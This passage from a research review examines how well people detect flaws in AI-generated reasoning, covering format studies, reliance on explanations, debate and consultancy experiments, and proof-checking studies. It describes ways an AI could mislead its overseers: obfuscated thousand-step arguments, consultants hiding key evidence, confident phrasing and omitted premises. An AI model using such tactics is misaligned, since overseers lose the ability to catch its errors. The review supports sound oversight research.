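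The studies may also appear to conflict because they used different proportions of flawed solutions. Nine out of ten solutions in the arithmetic study had a flaw, compared with 173 of the 400 judgements in Lim and colleagues' main test. If elaborate formats make readers more suspicious, they would look helpful in the arithmetic study, where most solutions were flawed, but would lead readers to reject more sound judgements in Lim and colleagues' test. The false-alarm counts lean towards this explanation, but there were so few false alarms that it is no more than a possibility.

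The results don't conflict much. Displaying the same reasoning with better tools for checking it probably helps people catch errors, and asking a model for a plan or a template probably doesn't. Researchers could test what structure adds by showing the same reasoning as static text, interactive text, a static graph and an interactive graph, with equal numbers of good and flawed solutions.

### Preference, trust and speed

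Lim and colleagues warn developers against choosing a format because users like it, since students most often voted Plan-and-Solve the most helpful format but were poor at locating its errors. But Plan-and-Solve led by only 13 votes to 11, and students were better judges on narrower questions. Plain steps got the most votes for making errors easy to detect (16 of 50). Least-to-Most got the most votes for making them easy to locate (13, against 10 for plain steps), and it came a close second to plain steps in the test.

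Wang and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between preference and performance. People liked maps less than text on the logic puzzles, where maps improved their performance, but rated maps as more engaging and helpful on the visual puzzles, where maps made it worse. In the arithmetic study, by contrast, the graph had the best results and the highest satisfaction, although students would rather have studied maths with interactive text. Preference doesn't always match performance, so asking people which format they like can't replace testing how well they perform with it.

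Trust is no better as a substitute. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta suggested an answer, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The table gives the share of cases in which people went along with Theta:

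| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The wrong answers seemed more plausible to begin with because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. People agreed with Theta's right answers more often than its wrong ones only when they had sources. They agreed with wrong answers least often when they had sources alone.

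People's ratings barely distinguished good explanations from bad ones. Without sources, they rated Theta's justification 5.52 out of 7 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. They were slightly more confident in their own answers when the explanation supported a wrong answer (5.47) than when it supported a right one (5.26). *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports the same pattern among people who could not verify the answer. Step-by-step reasoning and after-the-fact explanations made them accept more answers, right or wrong.

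Some of Theta's explanations were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally in the explanations for three particular questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

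Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When people did open one, they spent 2.1 minutes on the question instead of 1.1, and they were right 60% of the time instead of 49%. They chose when to look, so more careful people may account for part of that gain. Still, it is a reason not to treat speed as a benefit in itself. A format that saves time by making checking easier is useful, but people can also save time by checking less, and measuring time alone can't distinguish the two.

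### Automatic warnings

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool for checking reasoning that can run to more than a hundred steps. The tool splits the text into sentences and works out which earlier claims each one relies on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims and translates the logical steps into formulas that the program Z3 can test. Readers see a graph of the whole chain, with suspected errors in red and arcs to the later steps that depend on them. They can click on a suspected error to see the evidence against it.

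Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. But the study had no comparison group using plain text, and a high rating doesn't show that people located the errors correctly. One participant said that working out why a step was wrong still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

The researchers tested ReasonDiag's warnings on 13 pieces of reasoning in which human annotators had marked the errors sentence by sentence. On average, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its warnings were correct. At those rates, a text with ten errors would get about 26 warnings, 18 of them false. Asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong caught fewer errors (66%), but a larger share of its warnings were correct (43%).

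ReasonDiag's designers deliberately accepted the false warnings because dismissing a bad warning is easier than searching a long text for an unmarked error. That is sensible if readers check the warnings, but readers who simply trust them could go from raising too few objections to raising too many. A study with people would have to measure readers' false-alarm rate with and without the warnings.

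ReasonDiag would also have trouble with ethics. It flags a step whenever the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption, and a factual claim when sources conflict or are missing. Nearly every moral argument in ordinary prose leaves something unstated, so the tool would probably flag many harmless steps along with the few worth discussing. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues say that their design is untested in less structured settings such as legal argument, where it is less clear what counts as an error.

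### From arithmetic to moral arguments

Someone reading the clinic's argument can't check it by working out the right answer, as a student can by calculating the change in the pen problem. The high hit rates in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how many flaws people would catch in moral reasoning.

One large experiment measures this, but only for step-by-step prose. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers one explanation of a model's moral verdict on a situation described in a picture and a short text. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by removing an important premise or step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. They asked the workers whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error".

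| Explanation | Share flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

(The d′ values follow from the percentages and use the intact explanations for the false-alarm rate.)

People were about half as good at telling reasoning with omissions from intact reasoning as they were with the other two kinds of flaw. The question may have lowered the omission figure, because a reader who noticed a missing premise might not call it a factual or logical error. The workers also didn't have to say where the error was, so some may have flagged a flawed explanation for the wrong reason. The result is still worrying because omissions were the most common type of error when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models.

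The format experiments provide little evidence about omissions like the one in the clinic's argument. Lim and colleagues planted only wrong calculations and false premises. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among their nine types of error, but found no significant difference between formats for any single type, with only about 31 judgements per type in each format. A missing step is also easier to notice in arithmetic, where a number appears without explanation, than in the clinic's argument, which reads smoothly without the patient's request.

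Results about contradictions are more likely to carry over. People noticed most of the contradictions in Park and colleagues' moral explanations, and Kim and colleagues found that contradictions made people less willing to accept wrong factual answers. A format that puts conflicting claims side by side could plausibly help with both moral and factual questions. It wouldn't be enough in the clinic, where the conflicting claim is in the patient's notes.

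Structure might also help by removing confident language. In the moral experiment, phrases such as "without doubt" and "it is evident that" reduced people's odds of flagging an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone, while agreement and trust barely changed. The phrases could have made people more reluctant to object in general, which would reduce false alarms too. A formal derivation excludes such phrases, and a careful map or proof sketch would omit them, but nobody has tested whether removing them helps people catch more flaws.

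But formats that shorten text can remove words that affect its meaning. In Wang and colleagues' early interviews, people complained that boxes full of sentences were like reading the text again, so the designers shortened most claims to a subject, a relation and an object. This works for a factual claim such as "5am–6am: walking toward the Statue of Liberty". A moral premise shortened to "doctors – must not harm – patients" loses qualifiers such as "usually" or "unless she agrees", which determine whether it is true. The map shows the full text when the reader points at a box, but readers have no reason to look unless they already suspect a problem.

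The arithmetic study kept the original problem beside the reasoning, and this feature, its simplest, may be the one most worth borrowing. With the nurse's notes next to the assistant's argument, an overseer could see that the patient had asked to be told. The students also had a summary of the key facts. Summarizing a long medical record would save a lot of reading, but if the same assistant writes the summary, it may also omit the patient's request.

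## Experiments with step-by-step judging and debate

In the experiments described so far, one reader checked a whole argument alone. Researchers studying how people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves have tried splitting an argument among many judges, so that each checks one step, and giving the judge a second expert who attacks the argument.

### One step per judge

In 2020 the research organisation Ought tried step-by-step judging on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with a tree of subclaims, each backed by short quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine each step.

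The judges hadn't read the review, and they saw each step without the rest of its tree. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. At least four people judged each step. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

| Depth of tree | What judges saw | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | Accuracy |
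|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 26 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim, with quotes for and against it | 24 of 26 | 16 of 25 | 0.65 |
| 2 | The subclaims, and quotes for and against each, as separate steps | 24 of 25 | 14 of 24 | 0.69 |

At depth 2 the judges accepted only one false claim but also rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought cared most about keeping false claims out. After seeing the data, it chose the settings for each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. With two other settings, accuracy was only 0.59 and 0.55.

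To see why the settings matter so much, suppose four people judge the last step of the clinic's argument. They estimate how likely it is that the doctors ought to keep quiet, given that disclosure would harm the patient and doctors should not harm their patients. Their answers are 20%, 40%, 70% and 80%. If a step needs a median of at least 50% to pass, this one passes with 55%. If it needs at least 50% at the 25th percentile, which gives more weight to the doubters, it fails with 35%, so the whole argument fails too. Ought's judges disagreed about as widely as this on many steps.

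Longer trees make the problem worse. Say judges wrongly fail a good step 10% of the time and catch a bad step 70% of the time, independently of each other. A good four-step argument then fails 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time, and a four-step argument with one bad step fails 1 − 0.3 × 0.9³ = 78% of the time. With ten steps, the figures are 65% and 88%. The hit rate goes up, but the false-alarm rate goes up faster, and d′ falls from 1.8 for a single step to 1.2 for four steps and 0.8 for ten. In some of the extra hits, the judges also rejected the flawed argument only because they wrongly failed a good step.

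The weakest-link rule works when a conclusion depends on every premise, but moral arguments often give several independent reasons. If the assistant had added that the patient's doctor will be back tomorrow and could break the news better, that might justify waiting a day even if the argument about harm fails. A judge would have to put each reason in its own tree so that a bad reason doesn't count against a good one.

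Nobody in Ought's experiment read a whole tree, so the experiment can't show whether splitting up an argument works better than giving all of it to one person. Accuracy rose from depth 0 to depth 1 because judges were shown some evidence. Only the rise from depth 1 to depth 2 came from adding more structure, and Ought acknowledges that its results don't show a significant difference between those two depths.

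### Evidence that isn't there

Ought also looked into why judges went wrong at depth 2, using a different setting from the one that gave 0.69. Judges passed nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing.

One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception and was excited that the film was spreading. None of these shows that the reviewer was glad about the *political statement*, though they all seem to support the claim. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could see the gap but was allowed to reply only with quotes from the review, and could not use them to point out that something was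 missing.

The patient's request is a slightly different kind of omission because it is written down in the nurse's notes, and someone who had read them could have quoted it. But the judges in a weakest-link scheme don't have the notes. Whoever judges the step from distress to harm has no reason to ask what the patient wanted, and whoever judges the last step would have to think of the question unprompted. Splitting the argument gives each judge less context than an ordinary reader has, which is a disadvantage when the flaw is something the argument leaves out.

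Ought suggested letting the second expert make claims as well as quote. That would turn the rebuttals into something close to a debate.

### Adding an opponent

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, each trying to expose the other's mistakes, and a human judge picks the winner. The judge has to check only the points on which the debaters disagree. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honest debaters would usually win. In the clinic example, one model would argue for silence and the other would presumably quote the nurse's notes.

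The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about long science-fiction stories. Online workers then had 90 seconds with a story to choose between the two answers. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% when they also saw quotes the writers had picked out. Adding the writers' arguments to the quotes brought no further improvement, with workers right 71.7% of the time.

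However, the two writers had worked separately, so neither responded to the other's argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and the quotes. This difference could be due to chance. The judges who read the arguments and rebuttals were also confidently wrong more often, unless the payment scheme strongly encouraged them to abstain when unsure.

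In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judges read the story. Human debaters, many from New York University's debate team, could read it and show the judges short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with what they call consultancy, where the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter.

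In 46% of the wrong verdicts after a debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the session before anyone could answer the judge's final line of thought. After consultancies, 52% of the errors happened because the expert had kept the relevant evidence obscure. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate was no better than consultancy.

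A few months later, stronger models did produce a difference. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories, with models as the experts and verified quotes. People were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. In tests with language models as judges, more persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate, but a more persuasive lone consultant made them less accurate.

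Parrish's results and the later ones are compatible. Parrish's judges could look briefly at the story, and they saw the quotes whether or not they saw the arguments. The later judges depended on the experts for every fact, so they had much more to gain from a second expert who could supply what the first had left out.

### Claims that people already have views about

Hardly anyone has a prior opinion about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. To test whether debate helps people who do have prior opinions, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as how well cloth masks work, before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o.

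| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. It clearly beat consultancy only in the mainstream group, and mostly because consultancy made that group's judgments worse. Across both groups, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one.

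Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy result.

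The largest recent study provides weaker evidence for debate than its headline result suggests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology under several arrangements. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. But the debate group started below chance, and guessing again at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after debate and 39 of 80 after consultancy, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

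The judges may have scored so far below the 84% and 88% of the story experiments because the models in this study, unlike the earlier debaters, had no hidden text to quote from. This is only a guess, since the questions also differed. When several people's verdicts were combined by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy further.

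There is almost no evidence from human judges on moral claims. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, but the judge was a language model. Some newer work, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), is mainly about using debate to train models. Searches up to December 2026 found no experiment in which people watched a debate about a moral argument and judged whether the argument was flawed.

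The closest experiment is the one-sided challenge in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, which led about a third of participants to reverse a verdict on a trolley problem. The researchers had prepared an AI counterargument for each verdict, and participants knew that the AI had not judged them to be wrong. So an opponent can change people's minds without finding a flaw in their reasoning.

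### When the judge has already seen the answer

Consultancy is a tough test because the consultant is wrong half the time. A hospital, by contrast, would buy an assistant that is usually right, and the staff would see its recommendation before they started checking.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this more realistic case. In their first experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. They could question a chatbot whose answers were right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. Those who did were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no reliable benefit. Neither group did better than they would have by always accepting the chatbot's answer.

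That average may hide a benefit. When the chatbot was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who hadn't. They were also slower to move towards the chatbot's answer in general. The accuracy result matters because an overseer is there to catch the machine's mistakes, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning and then doing about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also got a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people who did the research without any AI help were also right 73% of the time.

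More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gained confidence whenever they confirmed any of its claims, and a wrong answer usually contains plenty of true claims. A nurse who checks the clinic assistant's advice against the notes could gain confidence in the same way. Every mention of the patient's anxiety would seem to support staying silent, and only one line would mention her request.

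The list of questions was a kind of structure, and it didn't help. The list may just have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to lead to anything useful. A good list might have helped, but the people who most need one can't tell whether it is good.

### Pointing at the flaw

An opponent can also help by writing a critique, without a full debate. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 study by William Saunders and others in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries of texts when they had critiques written by a model than when they worked unaided. The critiques pointed out important missing information as well as inaccuracies, so this is some of the most encouraging evidence about catching omissions.

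The figure doesn't show what share of the flaws people found. Someone who finds about six flaws instead of four could still be finding a small share of the total. It also leaves out false alarms. Readers can fairly easily check a critique of a summary against the original text. They could just as easily check a critique of the clinic's argument against the notes if it mentioned the request. But a critique that attacked the principle about harm would leave them with a moral question to settle.

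Debate experiments usually measure only whether the judge chose the right answer, not whether the judge could name the error. Recchia and colleagues built a dataset, FindTheFlaws, that lets researchers check both. It includes a small set of arguments about contract and evidence law, which are probably the closest to moral arguments. A single lawyer flagged 82% of the flawed sentences in them and only 4% of the good ones, but correctly described the error in just 59% of the flawed ones.

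Errors are even harder to identify when the conclusion is right. When an argument reached the correct verdict on some code through faulty reasoning, programmers identified the recorded error in 26% of cases. Debate won't necessarily fix this, because a debater arguing for the correct answer has no incentive to admit that a supporting argument is bad, and the opponent is busy defending the wrong answer.

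Debate also handles knowledge that is hard to explain badly. Recchia and colleagues imagine a model that has to convince a judge which word comes next in an unfinished document. The model may be very good at predicting the word but unable to explain how, so it could do better by arguing for a less likely word that is easier to defend. Moral judgement may sometimes work like this. An experienced nurse might sense that a patient wants to know the truth without being able to point to anything the patient said. In a debate, the nurse could lose to an opponent who argues clearly that the truth would cause harm.

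### When neither side can find the flaw

Everything so far assumes that the opponent can locate the mistake. A dishonest debater can try to prevent this with an argument of a thousand steps, one of which is wrong in a way that nobody can spot. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but not which step to attack. If the honest debater picks a step at random, the chance of hitting the bad one is 1 in 1,000, so the judge will almost certainly inspect a good step and side with the dishonest debater. Beth Barnes and others described this in 2020, and it is now called the problem of obfuscated arguments.

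When a long argument is flawed, its opponent may be unable to find the flaw. Judges can't solve this problem by distrusting long arguments, because some are sound, and opponents can't find a flaw in those either. Judging an argument by its weakest step doesn't solve the problem, since every step looks fine to the person who checks it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* mentions prover–estimator debate, a 2025 proposal by Jonah Brown-Cohen and others that changes the honest debater's job. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low. The process repeats with that smaller claim until the question is simple enough for a person to check.

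Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, and the estimator believes that exactly one is false but can't tell which. It can assign each a 90% probability of being true. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can't reliably show that any particular estimate is wrong. If it does know, challenging the estimates reveals information about where the flaw is. In both cases, the estimator's doubt about the main claim remains, even though nobody has found the mistake.

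This mathematical result holds only under certain conditions. One is that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion, and some long arguments don't meet it. The result also doesn't show that human judges would understand the exchange. A person who hears "one of these ten claims is probably false, but I can't tell you which" may find that less convincing than a confident argument for all ten.

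The clinic's argument doesn't have this problem, because anyone with the notes can see what it left out. The problem would matter more for advice based on adding up many small considerations, such as a recommendation on which of several hundred treatments a hospital should stop funding. The total could be wrong because of a few bad weights that neither debater can identify.

### Where the gains come from

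Much of the improvement in these experiments seems to come from access to evidence. In Khan and colleagues' study, people were 28 percentage points more accurate with debate than with no help. They were already 18 points more accurate with a single expert who was wrong half the time but could show them genuine passages from the story. For Parrish's first group of judges, quotes raised accuracy by five points before they read any arguments.

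Adding an opponent probably helps further. In the studies by Michael, Khan and Rahman and their colleagues, judges did about ten points better with debate than with consultancy. But an opponent also brings evidence, since each side quotes passages that the other would rather leave out. No group of judges saw both sides' quotes from these debates without the arguments, so the ten points can't all be credited to criticism.

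*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) comes closer to separating the two, although its judge was a language model. In one test, the judge read a single argument for each answer, with no replies. Some arguments came from models trained to win debates, and others from models trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. The judge was more accurate with the arguments from debate training. So training against an opponent may improve arguments even when no opponent replies, perhaps because models learn to avoid claims that the other side would expose.

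The evidence for structure alone is much weaker. Ought's extra layer of subclaims raised accuracy by four points, which could easily be chance, and the checklist in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment had no effect. If the assistant draws an argument map or proof sketch from its own argument, the overseer gets no new evidence and no opposing argument. Based on these results, a clinic with time for only one improvement should have a second model read the notes and argue against the first, with both models quoting the notes.

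That advice is safest for flaws like the missing request, which an opponent can prove by quoting the notes. No passage in the notes can show that doctors may sometimes harm their patients, so an opponent would have to offer a counterexample, such as surgery, and the overseer would have to judge whether it works. Human debate experiments have nearly always used questions with a known factual answer, so they give little idea of how well people would judge such counterexamples.

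## How people check mathematical proofs

If a structured format helps anywhere, it should help in mathematics. Mathematicians define their terms exactly and have long set out their arguments line by line, and each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't. Researchers have also measured how well people tell good proofs from bad ones, which almost nobody has done for moral arguments.

### Four attempts at one theorem

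Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates who had recently started a course on writing proofs. Each read four arguments, written by earlier students, for one theorem: if n is a positive whole number and n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Only one of the arguments is a proof, and it goes roughly like this. If n is not a multiple of 3, then n = 3k + 1 or n = 3k + 2 for some whole number k. Squaring gives 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 or 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Both are one more than a multiple of 3, so n² isn't a multiple of 3 either.

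The most deceptive of the other arguments, slightly tidied, was this:

1. Suppose n² is a multiple of 3.
2. Then n = 3m for some whole number m.
3. So n² = (3m)² = 9m² = 3(3m²).
4. So n is a multiple of 3.

The algebra in line 3 is right, but line 2 assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. At first, four of the eight students called the argument a proof and only two rejected it. One student said she could "see it better than the rest".

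The students then reread the arguments and talked them over with the interviewer. These are their verdicts at the start and the end:

| | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments rejected | 10 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Flawed arguments accepted | 8 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Unsure about a flawed argument | 6 of 24 | (no longer allowed) |
| Good proof accepted | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Good proof rejected | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

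Selden and Selden say that the students at first did about as well as chance, because only 46% of their verdicts were correct. That is a little harsh, since it counts "unsure" as a mistake. When the students gave a definite verdict, they were right 15 times out of 23, though with so few verdicts that could still be luck.

The share of flawed proofs that the students caught rose from 42% to 75%. Nobody ended up rejecting the good proof, so the students hadn't just become more suspicious. They were reading the same pages as before, but the interviewer kept asking them to explain what they had read. Some of these questions may have been hints, however. The interviewer, who also taught their course, asked one student who had accepted the circular argument whether it was good enough for a proof, and a student might reasonably take that as a sign that it wasn't.

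Most of the errors students noticed were small, such as a letter standing for two different numbers. Only two students saw that the circular argument proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3 then so is n². They were also the only two who had proved the theorem themselves before reading the arguments. It might help an overseer to think about a question before reading the machine's answer, although one of these two students also misread a different argument because it reminded her of her own false start.

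### What experts do differently

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, gave eight mathematicians the same four arguments, along with some harder ones. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), gave them to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students and recorded their eye movements. The table shows how many people rejected each of the five arguments used in both studies.

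| Argument | Weber's mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many errors | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Circular | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| False claim about primes | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 18 |
| Missing step | 5 of 8 | 7 of 12 | 14 of 18 |
| Good proof | 1 of 8 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 18 |

On the three clearly flawed arguments, the mathematicians caught the flaw 60 times out of 60. The students caught it 26 times out of 54, and they rejected the good proof almost as often as the bad ones. Their d′ comes to about 0.2, where 0 would mean that they couldn't tell the difference at all. (This is rough, because it relies on a single good proof.)

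The argument about primes is the most similar to the clinic's. Its conclusion, that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, is true. Every step follows except one general claim, that any number leaving a remainder of 1 must have a prime factor that also does. The number 9 leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor, 3, does not. Like "doctors should never harm their patients", the claim sounds right but fails on a simple example.

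Mathematicians are used to looking for such examples. Weber recorded 77 occasions when they were unsure of a step but then accepted it with an explanation. In 19 of those, they relied on examples, such as trying a few numbers and finding no exception, and twice they settled for a single example. Checking examples is quick, but it doesn't prove the step.

Every argument in these studies was for a true theorem, so students who judged by the conclusion would have accepted them all. The experiments can't show how much of the students' trouble came from belief bias, or how often mathematicians would miss a subtler flaw in a longer proof.

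The eye-tracking gives some idea of how the mathematicians read the proofs. Mathematicians and students both spent about six minutes in total on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logic. They also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for students. Most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

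Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason that connects one line to the next. In the argument about primes, mathematicians looked back and forth 14.9 more times at links that needed a reason than at links that didn't. For students the difference was 5.0. However, six of the eight links needed a reason, so part of the gap between the two groups could be because mathematicians looked back more often everywhere.

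Mathematicians' accounts of how they read proofs are less reliable than records of their eye movements. Several of Weber's participants said that they first skim a proof for the general idea. But in the eye-tracking study, mathematicians spent half their reading time, on average, before they looked at the last line. One mathematician told the researchers that she usually scans a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. Asking overseers how they check an argument may be just as misleading.

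### When experts disagree

The last two rows of the table make it hard to count flaws. In the argument with a missing step, the student writes that n × n is a multiple of 3 and concludes that n is too. All of Weber's mathematicians noticed that this follows from a standard theorem about primes, but they hesitated because they didn't know whether students on that course could take the theorem for granted. One declined to give a verdict for that reason.

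The objections to the good proof were partly about style. One mathematician in Inglis and Alcock's study said that the student had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order. A better layout might therefore reduce false alarms, even among experts.

In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 mathematicians to evaluate one calculus argument. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually didn't change their minds after reading an objection other mathematicians had raised, so pointing out a possible flaw isn't enough if the reader doesn't think it matters.

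Mathematicians usually agree about whether an argument is a proof, though. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked nearly 100 mathematicians about five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% agreed about two ordinary textbook proofs and an argument that only gave examples. They split over a proof that relied on a computer, which 62% accepted, and one that consisted of a picture, which 39% accepted.

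Who wrote the argument matters too. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Some said they would work harder to make sense of something odd from a colleague, but would assume a student had made a mistake. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians' judgements of identical arguments also depended on who had supposedly written them. Relying on the author's reputation is a sensible way to save time, but it also means that as an AI system earns a reputation for being right, people will work harder to make sense of its odd steps, including the wrong ones.

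### Rewriting the proof

Several people have tried to make proofs easier to check by changing how authors write them. In 1983 Uri Leron, who studied mathematics education, proposed arranging a proof in levels. The top level gives the main idea in a few sentences, and lower levels fill in the details. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport later proposed a stricter version, in which every step has a number and a stated reason, and any step can have numbered steps of its own. In roughly his style, the good proof becomes:

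```
Theorem. If n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3.

1. It is enough to show that if n is not a multiple of 3,
   then n² is not a multiple of 3.
     Reason: the two statements are logically equivalent.
2. If n is not a multiple of 3, then n = 3k+1 or n = 3k+2.
     Reason: dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2.
3. If n = 3k+1, then n² is not a multiple of 3.
     3.1  n² = 3(3k² + 2k) + 1          Reason: algebra
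     3.2  n² leaves a remainder of 1    Reason: 3.1
4. If n = 3k+2, then n² is not a multiple of 3.
     4.1  n² = 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1      Reason: algebra
     4.2  n² leaves a remainder of 1    Reason: 4.1
5. The theorem is true.                 Reason: 1, 2, 3 and 4
```

Leron would start by explaining in words that the proof splits the numbers that aren't multiples of 3 into two kinds and shows that neither kind has a square that is a multiple of 3.

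It would be hard to write the circular argument this way, because its author would have to give a reason for n = 3m, and the only one available is the theorem itself. In his 1995 article *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport describes an error he once found in a textbook proof. When he returned to the proof many years later, he could see nothing wrong, however often he reread it. He began to rewrite it as a structured proof and found the error again within minutes.

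Lamport found the error by writing out the structure himself, which an overseer who receives a finished structure from an AI system doesn't do. The system might catch some of its own mistakes by writing in this style, or it might just give "algebra" as the reason for a step that doesn't follow.

The tests with readers are less encouraging. When Evan Fuller and colleagues compared Leron's format with ordinary proofs in 2011, students who read the structured version were better at recognising a good summary of the proof. They did no better on other questions, and some complained that the format made them jump around. The study tested only how well students understood correct proofs, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a flaw.

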